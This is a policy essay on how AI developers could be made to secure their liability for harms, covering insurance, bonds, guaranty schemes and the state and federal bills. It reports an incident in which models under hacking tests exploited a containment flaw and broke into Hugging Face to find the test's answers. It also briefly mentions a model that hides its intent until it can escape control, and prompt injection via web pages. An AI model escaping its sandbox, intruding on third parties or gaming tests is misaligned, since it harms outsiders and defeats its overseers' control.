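A surety could provide the guarantee instead, usually for 1 to 5 percent of the bond amount, according to Costanza and Cornwell. That price comes from construction, where sureties have long experience of what goes wrong. For a new kind of harm, a surety would face the same uncertainty as everyone else and would probably ask for collateral or refuse to issue the bond.

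Moral hazard can affect whoever holds a bond as well as the firm that posts it. An employer that holds a worker's bond may be tempted to accuse a good worker of shirking, and an agency short of funds may be tempted to keep a deposit it should return. Costanza and Cornwell suggested having an independent agency hold the deposits and a body similar to a court settle disputes. An agency could also return deposits too readily, especially if a large employer says it needs the money to survive.

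The hardest disputes would be about proof. Shogren and his co-authors gave the example of farmland pollution, where harm is difficult to trace to a particular farm. Costanza and Cornwell would make the firm prove that it is owed a refund, so the public would not lose out because the evidence was unclear. But a firm may be unable to prove that even a safe chemical will not cause cancer in 30 years. The agency then has to hold the money for decades or return it before anyone can know whether the harm will appear.

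Somebody also has to decide what counts as the worst credible case. At Summitville, regulators would have had to ask what would happen if the permit's water calculation was wrong. If they had then required a deposit anywhere near the eventual $226 million, Galactic would probably never have opened the mine.

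## AI liability and insurance at the end of 2026

The bond for the Summitville mine was far too small, but companies that train AI models do not seem to need one. No American law appears to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to show that they could pay for harm their models might cause. The closest requirements, in Illinois and New York, do not make developers set aside money for victims. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that both states now require frontier developers to get outside audits, and that Illinois also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

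### What a developer owes a stranger

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to keep them off the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September, according to Allen.

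The break-in affected no customer data, but a victim with much larger losses would face the same legal questions. Such a victim would probably have to prove negligence. OpenAI could argue that nobody had known about the flaw, and the victim could reply that anyone testing a model's hacking ability should expect it to look for unknown flaws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the businesses that use its models.

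Some victims may find it easier to sue under product liability, because they can sue over a defect in the product instead of the developer's conduct. It used to be unclear whether software counted as a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court allowed a claim over a chatbot's design to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide. But that ruling did not decide whether the developer had to pay, and other courts may disagree.

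The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible.

Developers' contracts also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Suppose a clinic pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and owes a patient $5 million because the model missed a cancer. The clinic can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The patient never signed the contract, so they can still sue OpenAI, but they would have to win one of these uncertain claims.

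### The administration and Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October the White House's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

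Liability works only if victims can win their cases. If a developer expects victims to win one case in four regardless of its precautions, it will treat $1 billion of harm as a cost of $250 million.

Several proposals in Congress would make the law clearer or stricter:

| Proposal | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI systems as products, so that victims can sue developers over defects | Senate bill, 2025 |
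| Talks led by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Developers must design models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government can block unsafe releases | No published text in mid-September 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators when AI agents hack | Senate bill, autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers are liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | House discussion draft, October 2026 |

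Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is the closest of these to general strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so courts would still have to decide what was reasonable.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer (a business that uses someone else's model) can be liable for misusing or modifying the model, but can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The deployer could therefore have to pay if the developer went bankrupt, much as former owners of an offshore platform pay when the current owner fails.

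### The Future of Life Institute's model act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify the training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like the use of explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for any harm that reached one of four thresholds:

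- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

It would be no defence that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

The deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so they need not come from one disaster. If 500 million people used a company's chatbot and it caused one death a year for every 5 million of them, the company would reach 100 deaths. The bill could therefore cover much more than its title suggests, though the victims' families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the deaths.

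Victims of harms below the thresholds would have to rely on existing law. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly not have met them. The bill therefore imposes strict liability mainly for the largest harms, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

#### Who would pay

The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and that control a model capable of catastrophic harm. It also covers anyone with day-to-day managerial authority over the company's development, testing or release of models. Passive investors and lenders are exempt, much as lenders have been under Superfund since 1996. The exemption should prevent the alarm over credit that followed *Fleet Factors*. However, a parent company could protect itself by leaving safety decisions to its subsidiary, as parents can under *Bestfoods*.

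Liability is joint and several among all the frontier developers that contributed to the model. Suppose one developer licenses a model to another, which trains it further. The model then does $20 billion of harm, and the second developer is responsible for four-fifths of it but has only $2 billion. The first developer has to pay the other $18 billion, although its own share is $4 billion. It would have good reason to check the second developer's safety record and finances before licensing the model, as Apache had when it sold its platforms to Fieldwood.

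A developer cannot choose its users in this way if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run or modify the model and the developer cannot recall it. The bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. A fixed period makes the risk easier to insure. But the bill's general rule on strict liability has no time limit and also covers developers that release weights, so a court might have to decide whether liability ends after five years.

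The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, though other laws still apply to them. It would bar a developer from using a contract to make its customers cover its liability. This puts the cost on the companies that know most about how the model works, but it does little to encourage a hospital or bank to use the model carefully.

#### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not require developers to hold insurance, post a bond or keep a minimum amount of assets. Its findings describe harms too large for any victim, deployer or downstream provider to "absorb or insure against", but do not address whether a developer could do so.

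A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also has no such requirement. It sets no minimum level of harm, but victims would have to show the model was defective. Courts would consider how well people could control the model, how the developer had tested it and what safeguards it had. Deployers and distributors could be jointly liable too. The bill would apply to models released before it became law if the harm came afterwards, so a developer could owe damages for a release it could no longer undo.

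No state seems to have enacted either bill, and Congress might prevent states from doing so. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws.

Some states are considering less liability instead. Connecticut will begin a pilot in July 2027 in which licensed private organisations verify the safety of AI systems, and courts will give their findings some weight as evidence. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would go further and presume that the developer of a verified system is not liable for the risks the verifier checked. Allen recommends licensing such verifiers, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded Allen's study.

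### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Many insurers are excluding AI risks from ordinary business policies, much as they excluded pollution in the 1980s. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

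Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that it had used AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Not every insurer with permission to use an exclusion will do so, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own.

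Allen cites a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap because it includes combinations that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. When the table appeared in October 2025, businesses could still get insurance for injuries and property damage caused by defective AI.

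#### Cover for developers

Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not much compared with the harm they might cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is less than a third of the property damage needed to trigger the model act. Specialised AI insurers mostly serve businesses that use AI, and offer each business up to $25 million or $50 million of cover.

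Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving at once. If a warehouse burns down, other warehouses are usually unaffected, so an insurer can use premiums from thousands of them to pay for one fire. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one defect could lead to thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI, which makes it hard to charge careful ones less.

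OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Unless a captive buys cover from outside insurers, all its money comes from the company it insures. Such a captive might make the company set aside money for losses, but otherwise it offers victims little more than a self-bond.

Kenneth Abraham, who wrote in 1987 that Superfund-style liability for injuries was very likely to be uninsurable, is more optimistic about AI. In May 2026 he and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued that concerns about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that existing policies already paid some AI claims, and expected a specialised market to develop as it had for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, but a market that can cover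 thousands of small claims may be unable to cover a single loss of $20 billion.

### Could developers pay?

The largest developers can pay for some big losses. According to Allen, Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune's report on the company's November securities filing.

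However, revenue does not show how much money is available for victims. Fortune reports that the same filing showed an operating loss for the quarter and about $895 billion of future spending commitments. Anthropic would probably have to keep growing to pay for these commitments, and a serious accident could stop that growth.

A developer's market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it reflects the profits investors expect. A court can take the company's cash, equipment and rights in its models, but normally not its shareholders' other property.

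Suppose a developer with a market value of $800 billion causes $200 billion of harm. If its customers stay, it may be able to sell new shares to pay the victims. Or it could go through bankruptcy and give the victims shares, as Arch and Peabody did with their creditors. But if customers leave or the government shuts down the model, the developer may be worth only the $50 billion its remaining assets would sell for. BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill because its other oil fields were still profitable. A company that depends on one family of models may have no similar source of income, unlike Google, which has large businesses outside AI.

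The victims might also have to share the $50 billion with other creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid first. If the developer then had to cancel computing contracts and owed its suppliers $300 billion, the suppliers and victims would usually rank equally. Together with the victims' $200 billion, claims would total $500 billion, so each group would get 10 cents on the dollar. The victims would receive $20 billion, instead of the full $50 billion they would receive without the suppliers' claims. Those claims might be smaller if the suppliers could rent some of the computing capacity to someone else.

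Market value matters more for deterrence. The owners of the $800 billion company could lose its entire value in an accident, even if victims could collect only $50 billion. That gives them a strong reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, whatever the liability rules. But the judgment-proof problem remains for accidents that do more harm than the company is worth. If an accident did $8 trillion of harm, the owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

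## Proposals to make AI developers secure their liabilities

If an AI developer might cause more harm than it could pay for, someone else has to guarantee the rest. Since 2024, writers on AI policy have proposed five main schemes for getting that money from insurers, rival developers, investors and the government. No legislature seems to have adopted any of them.

| Scheme | Most it would pay | Who sets the price | Who pays if the developer cannot |
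|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance, with extra damages for near misses | Rises with the model's dangerous capabilities | Insurers, and courts for the extra damages | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Compulsory catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer | About $2 billion or more for each developer | The specialised insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Shared residual liability | No fixed limit | A formula | The other developers |
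| AI Superfund | A share of what a state spends on AI harms | The state | Nobody, so the public bears the cost |
| Catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first, for five developers together | Investors, guided by a safety rating | The investors |

### Insurance and damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. According to a notice for one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026), he proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss.

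A developer would need insurance before training a powerful model, based on the capabilities it expected, and again before releasing the model, based on tests. If no insurer would sell a policy the developer could afford, the project would stop. An insurer with its own money at stake could refuse to cover the worst risks, as with private cover for fuel tanks. This matters most when a developer's managers underestimate the danger.

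The punitive damages would make developers pay for catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor cyberattack. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for each minor attack, the flaw costs the developer an extra $100 million a year on average. The developer then has a good reason to fix the flaw, even though it could never pay the $1 trillion.

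*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections to using punitive damages this way. Courts have never done it, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. Near misses that point to a catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would also have to estimate the odds of catastrophe case by case, and the awards might be so erratic that developers would do better to hire lawyers than to invest in safety. In the example, a jury that put the odds at 1 in 1,000 would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion.

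Weil thinks overcoming the lack of precedent would probably require a new statute, since courts now reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. He would also reduce the award if the precautions that would have prevented the minor accident would have done little to prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise, developers could save money by preventing only the minor accidents that serve as warnings. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method fails if no near misses precede a catastrophe. He also expects liability to work badly for diffuse harms such as election misinformation, and warns that strict rules could drive developers abroad.

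The insurance requirement depends on liability but not on near misses. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that if the law excuses developers from paying for harm, their premiums will no longer reflect the risk.

Strict liability can also make the public pay for duplicate insurance, a cost its supporters often overlook. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers must insure against the same injuries, they pass the cost on to the public through higher prices. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday injuries, but it would matter less under a law like the Future of Life Institute's model act, which mainly targets disasters.

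### A specialised insurer for catastrophes

Trout, who works for an AI insurer that did not fund the research, proposes his own plan for compulsory insurance. Insurance can make a company more or less careful, depending on what the insurer does. Trout argues that it is most likely to make companies more careful about rare catastrophes that hurt strangers, because uninsured companies neglect these risks most. He says they do so because they could not pay for the damage, are racing their rivals, and tend to have overconfident founders.

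How hard an insurer works to prevent losses depends partly on how much it stands to lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Competition can weaken this effort, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Mutual insurers have the best record of preventing losses. The liability rule also matters because, under negligence, a company that meets its industry's usual standards generally owes nothing, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer those standards to stay low.

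Insurers are more likely to merely spread losses when they compete to sell many small policies against frequent accidents. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds financed by a flat tax, such as the one for oil spills.

His best evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture between insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and adjusts the plant's premium. According to a 1981 study, insurers' premiums implied one serious reactor accident every 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated one every 20,000. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

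Trout also cites the research on fuel tanks as evidence about catastrophic pollution, but the average tank leak costs far too little to count as a catastrophe. Trout's argument about catastrophes therefore depends heavily on nuclear power, a technology that changes slowly.

Under his plan, only the few most advanced developers would need cover, of about $2 billion or more each. The policies would have to include risks that insurers normally exclude, such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not insure themselves through their own captive insurers, because that would do little to change their behaviour.

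After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expected them mostly to refuse to sell much more than $500 million. He would use that refusal to push developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers did not, regulators would make insurance companies set up a joint insurer. Even at 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

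The plan's $2 billion policy is very small compared with the losses it is meant to address. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $200 billion of harm, victims could collect 26 percent of their losses with the policy, compared with 25 percent without it. The plan would therefore do little about the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers. Its main benefit would be an outside inspector that loses money if it misses a problem.

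### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers have already failed at a similar job. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff see little sign that the insurance made companies more secure.

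Insurers lacked good data because companies did not have to report most attacks, and old data soon became useless as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also had trouble checking a customer's security. Most relied on questionnaires, but a company might truthfully answer that it required a second login step and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing business to competitors. Premiums generally depended on a company's revenue and industry, so better security saved the customer little or nothing.

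Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers often failed to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they sent to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might use it in court. Insurers thus helped customers limit their legal liability without making attacks less likely. They protected themselves from the worst losses by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sold.

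Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers. Few serious incidents are public, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how to make a model safe. Insurers may do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to study. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff would rather the government require incident reports, audits and tests, though they accept that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

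Trout's plan answers part of this case. A single insurer that developers had to use would not risk losing customers to a competitor, and with only a few developers to watch, it could inspect each one closely. It could also refuse cover until a developer adopted a particular safeguard, even without knowing how much the safeguard was worth. Even premiums based only on size would discourage some risky activity.

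Trout is less convincing about the data. He notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. Schwarcz and Wolff do not dispute that insurers charged enough overall, and the figure does not show that insurers could tell safe customers from risky ones. Trout also attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but the pandemic cannot explain a surge that began in 2019.

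### Rivals as guarantors

If developers had to guarantee one another's liabilities, insurers would not need to supply the money. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that when one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, all the others should cover the rest. Friedman took the idea from state guaranty associations, in which insurance companies pay the claims of a member that fails. A formula would set each developer's share, using figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

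Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of harm and can pay only $40 billion. If the formula assigns B, C and D 50, 30 and 20 percent of the remaining $60 billion, they owe $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

This could give B a reason to care about A's safety. Suppose a precaution would cost A $300 million a year and cut the annual chance of the accident by half a percentage point. A would save only $200 million a year on average, so it would not pay for the precaution alone. But B would save $150 million a year on average, so if it contributed $120 million a year, both companies would come out ahead.

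For that to happen, B would have to know about the precaution and be able to check that A had taken it. Developers keep much of their work secret, and the duty to pay would not by itself give B a right to inspect A's models or delay a release. Former owners of offshore platforms face a similar liability, but they can at least choose their buyers and ask for security, while a developer cannot choose its rivals.

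Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects developers to solve this themselves by forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have, or by agreeing on joint safety measures. He thinks such agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that the statute could exempt them to remove any doubt.

Companies sometimes police one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. But American utilities mostly had local monopolies at the time, so they gave up little by sharing information, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

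The formula also sets each developer's share of its rivals' bills by computing power and revenue, which measure its size rather than how careful it is. A developer that spent more on safety would still owe the same share. Cyber insurance premiums also failed to reflect how careful the policyholder was.

Critics may also worry that developers will take more risks if rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has, so the developer's owners would lose as much as they do now. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose survival might help safety, for example because it was close to a research breakthrough, but such exceptions would weaken the deterrent.

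Even with a good formula, the guarantors might be unable to pay. A catastrophe bad enough to bankrupt one developer might also drive away the others' customers and investors, just as one event could hurt all the coal companies in a bond pool.

### An AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes that states consider charging AI companies for the public costs of AI. He based the idea on a Vermont law that makes the largest sources of greenhouse gases pay part of the state's costs from climate change. Developers might pay towards recovery from cyberattacks that their models made easier, and large employers that replaced workers with AI might help pay to support and retrain those workers.

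Despite its name, the scheme would not require companies to set money aside in advance, so a developer that had already gone bankrupt would contribute nothing. It resembles Superfund's liability rules more than Superfund's trust fund.

The state would also have to work out how much of the harm AI had caused. If it spent $100 million on recovering from cyberattacks and AI was responsible for a fifth of the damage, developers would owe $20 million, but AI's share would be very hard to prove. Frazier admits this is "a big assumption". He thinks dividing the bill among developers would be easier, because a few companies supply the most popular models. But if the state divided it by number of users, a developer with strong safeguards would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

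Frazier advised states to watch how the climate laws fared. Jones (2026) reports in *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* that by November 2026 two federal judges had struck down New York's version for conflicting with federal authority. That law was meant to raise $75 billion. An AI law would not raise the same questions about emissions, but Congress could still override it.

### Catastrophe bonds

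AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors to cover AI catastrophes, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would buy a bond from a company set up for the purpose, which would hold their money in safe assets. The AI developer would pay the investors a high return each year. If a catastrophe met the terms of the bond, the company would use their money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

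The closest environmental equivalent is a cash trust fund, except that here the cash belongs to investors. Because the money is set aside from the start, it would still be available if the developer or the whole AI industry failed.

The cover would be expensive. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand a return of 10 to 14 percent because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The expected payout would be only $7 million to $10 million a year, so developers might not buy the cover unless the law required it. AI Frontiers suggests that a mandate and growing investor confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

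The bond's terms also have to define a catastrophe. If the bond pays only after a court has awarded damages, victims may wait years. It could instead pay after an easily measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission. But that event might do no harm, and a disaster might happen without it. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a set total. That would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but it would give each developer less reason to be careful.

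AI Frontiers would reward safer developers by tying the return each one pays investors to an independent safety rating. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that bonds can do much to achieve this. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to do the audits and tests that an insurer needs. These bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. Investors might also dislike losing money on an AI bond just as their technology shares fell. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but that would add to the cost.

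### Losses that only a government could cover

Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets could absorb a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For larger catastrophes, they suggest an arrangement like the one for American nuclear power, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. A mutual or shared liability could cover the AI industry's share.

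A free government guarantee would encourage developers to take risks at the public's expense. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the chance of disaster. The government would estimate that chance by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay respondents more for answers that were more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most other respondents are honest. A developer would still want to understate the danger to lower its own fee, so the government could calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answers.

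Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Their objection applies to Trout's fee and also to the insurance requirement in Weil's own scheme, since an insurer has to estimate the same risk to set a premium. An insurer can at least refuse to cover a model it does not understand, while the government would have to set a fee for it under Trout's plan.

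## How AI harms differ from pollution, and what a bond could cover

Insurers and regulators pricing AI risk face problems that rarely come up with fuel tanks or coal mines. Some make it harder to hold a developer liable, and others make it harder to guarantee in advance that the developer can pay. However, AI risk is easier to handle than pollution in a few respects.

### Tracing the harm

An AI harm leaves no residue that investigators could test, as they could test the soil at Arvin to identify the pesticides in it. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil considers a model that one company trains, a second adapts to a particular task and a third sells. If the model hurts somebody, he thinks the victim could potentially sue all three, with joint and several liability in most states. But the victim would first have to show that a company had been careless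 or had done something abnormally dangerous.

Evidence of what caused an AI harm may not exist unless somebody chose to keep it. If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, the fault could lie in the underlying model or in the software built around it. To find out which, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model by itself and checking any data that the hospital's supplier used to adapt it. An investigator needs good logs to do this. An AI agent may also have followed a malicious instruction hidden on a web page that has since changed or disappeared. But an investigator could learn far more from a complete log than from a heap of rusted drums, so requiring companies to keep logs would remove much of the difficulty.

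Logs help less if a criminal uses the model, because the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They would apply the same principle to AI companies.

Difficulty tracing harm to its source mainly weakens liability. It also weakens financial assurance, but only because a guarantor normally doesn't pay until the victim has a valid claim against someone.

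### Costs that may never come

A coal company will certainly have to refill its pit, but an AI catastrophe may never happen. This is a serious problem for assurance, because the developer has to pay for a guarantee every year and there is no finished job, like the removal of an offshore platform, after which the regulator can safely return the security. Liability doesn't have this problem, since a developer that does no harm pays nothing.

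The closest AI equivalent of closing a mine is probably winding up a failed developer. Somebody would have to keep its most dangerous models secure or delete them, and help customers that still relied on its systems. An ordinary bond could pay for this work because a regulator could estimate its cost, but the bond would not compensate victims of an accident.

### Copies and borders

An inspector can return to a mine every year to see whether the replanted vegetation has survived. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to machines all over the world, and fixing the original does not fix the copies. A court could still hold the developer liable, but nobody can tell how many people are running the model or when the risk has ended, so it is hard to decide what a bond should cost or when to return it.

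Publishing a model's weights can also lead to harm for which the publisher is unlikely to be held liable. Weil suggests in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a powerful open model could help other companies catch up with the leading developers, and that the leading developers might then release new products carelessly. If one of those products caused an accident, the victims could not plausibly sue the open model's publisher.

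AI harms often cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Victims who won a case against the developer might still struggle to collect damages if the developer had few assets in their country.

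Financial assurance could help claimants recover from foreign developers. The United States requires foreign ships to have a guarantor that claimants can sue directly, and a country could require the same of a foreign developer that sells access to its models there. The country could not enforce this rule against someone who downloads a model's weights.

### Too few accidents to learn from

Insurers could learn how often fuel tanks leak because there were hundreds of thousands of them. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and records of smaller incidents are hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about four and a half times each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data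 are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

Over the same period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing developers over deaths. A falling rate of small failures is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a disaster.

The data also go out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence premiums. At that pace, agents would go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in a year, so last year's claims would involve a much less capable product.

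The lack of data weakens assurance more than liability, because a court can measure the damage after an accident but an insurer has to estimate it beforehand. Still, Trout finds that insurers have priced some rare disasters fairly well, including nuclear accidents, once they knew what kind of event to look for. They priced terrorism badly before the September 2001 attacks, when they had not seriously considered anything on that scale.

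### Losses beyond anyone's means

Trout estimates that one company could get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and only by combining several policies. The September 2001 attacks cost the United States about $150 billion, and COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses there. If an AI model helped someone start a similar pandemic, the developer and its insurers could pay for only a tiny part of the harm. If AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and no court to award damages.

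Size weakens both liability and assurance, because the judgment-proof problem returns for any harm beyond what the developer and its guarantors can pay together.

Trout and colleagues argue that insuring against smaller disasters may still help control the risk of extinction, because the two risks are related. This is plausible if the same precautions prevent both, as tight security around a dangerous model might. It is less plausible for a danger that gives no warning, such as the model Weil describes, which appears to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. An insurer would have no small claims from such a model to learn from.

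### Where AI is the easier case

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A regulator could review each closely, which the Bureau of Land Management can hardly do for 91,000 wells. But an insurer cannot spread a very large loss across so few customers.

The timing is also better for requiring security from AI developers. Wyoming asked Alpha for proper security when the company was already failing, but the largest AI developers now have growing revenues and can raise money from investors.

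AI developers have no equivalent of waste buried decades ago. An insurer would not have to worry about what a customer did decades earlier, and there is no orphan share (the liability of polluters that are defunct or insolvent) to divide among the remaining companies. Open models are a partial exception, since copies that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation whatever laws come later.

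### How large should the bond be?

Suppose experts agree that a serious accident with a certain model has a 70 percent chance of costing $1 billion, a 25 percent chance of costing $10 billion and a 5 percent chance of costing $100 billion. (These figures are invented.) A P70 bond, which has a 70 percent chance of covering the full cost, would be $1 billion. The average loss is much higher:

0.70 × $1 billion + 0.25 × $10 billion + 0.05 × $100 billion = $8.2 billion

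The worst case is $100 billion, more than 12 times the average.

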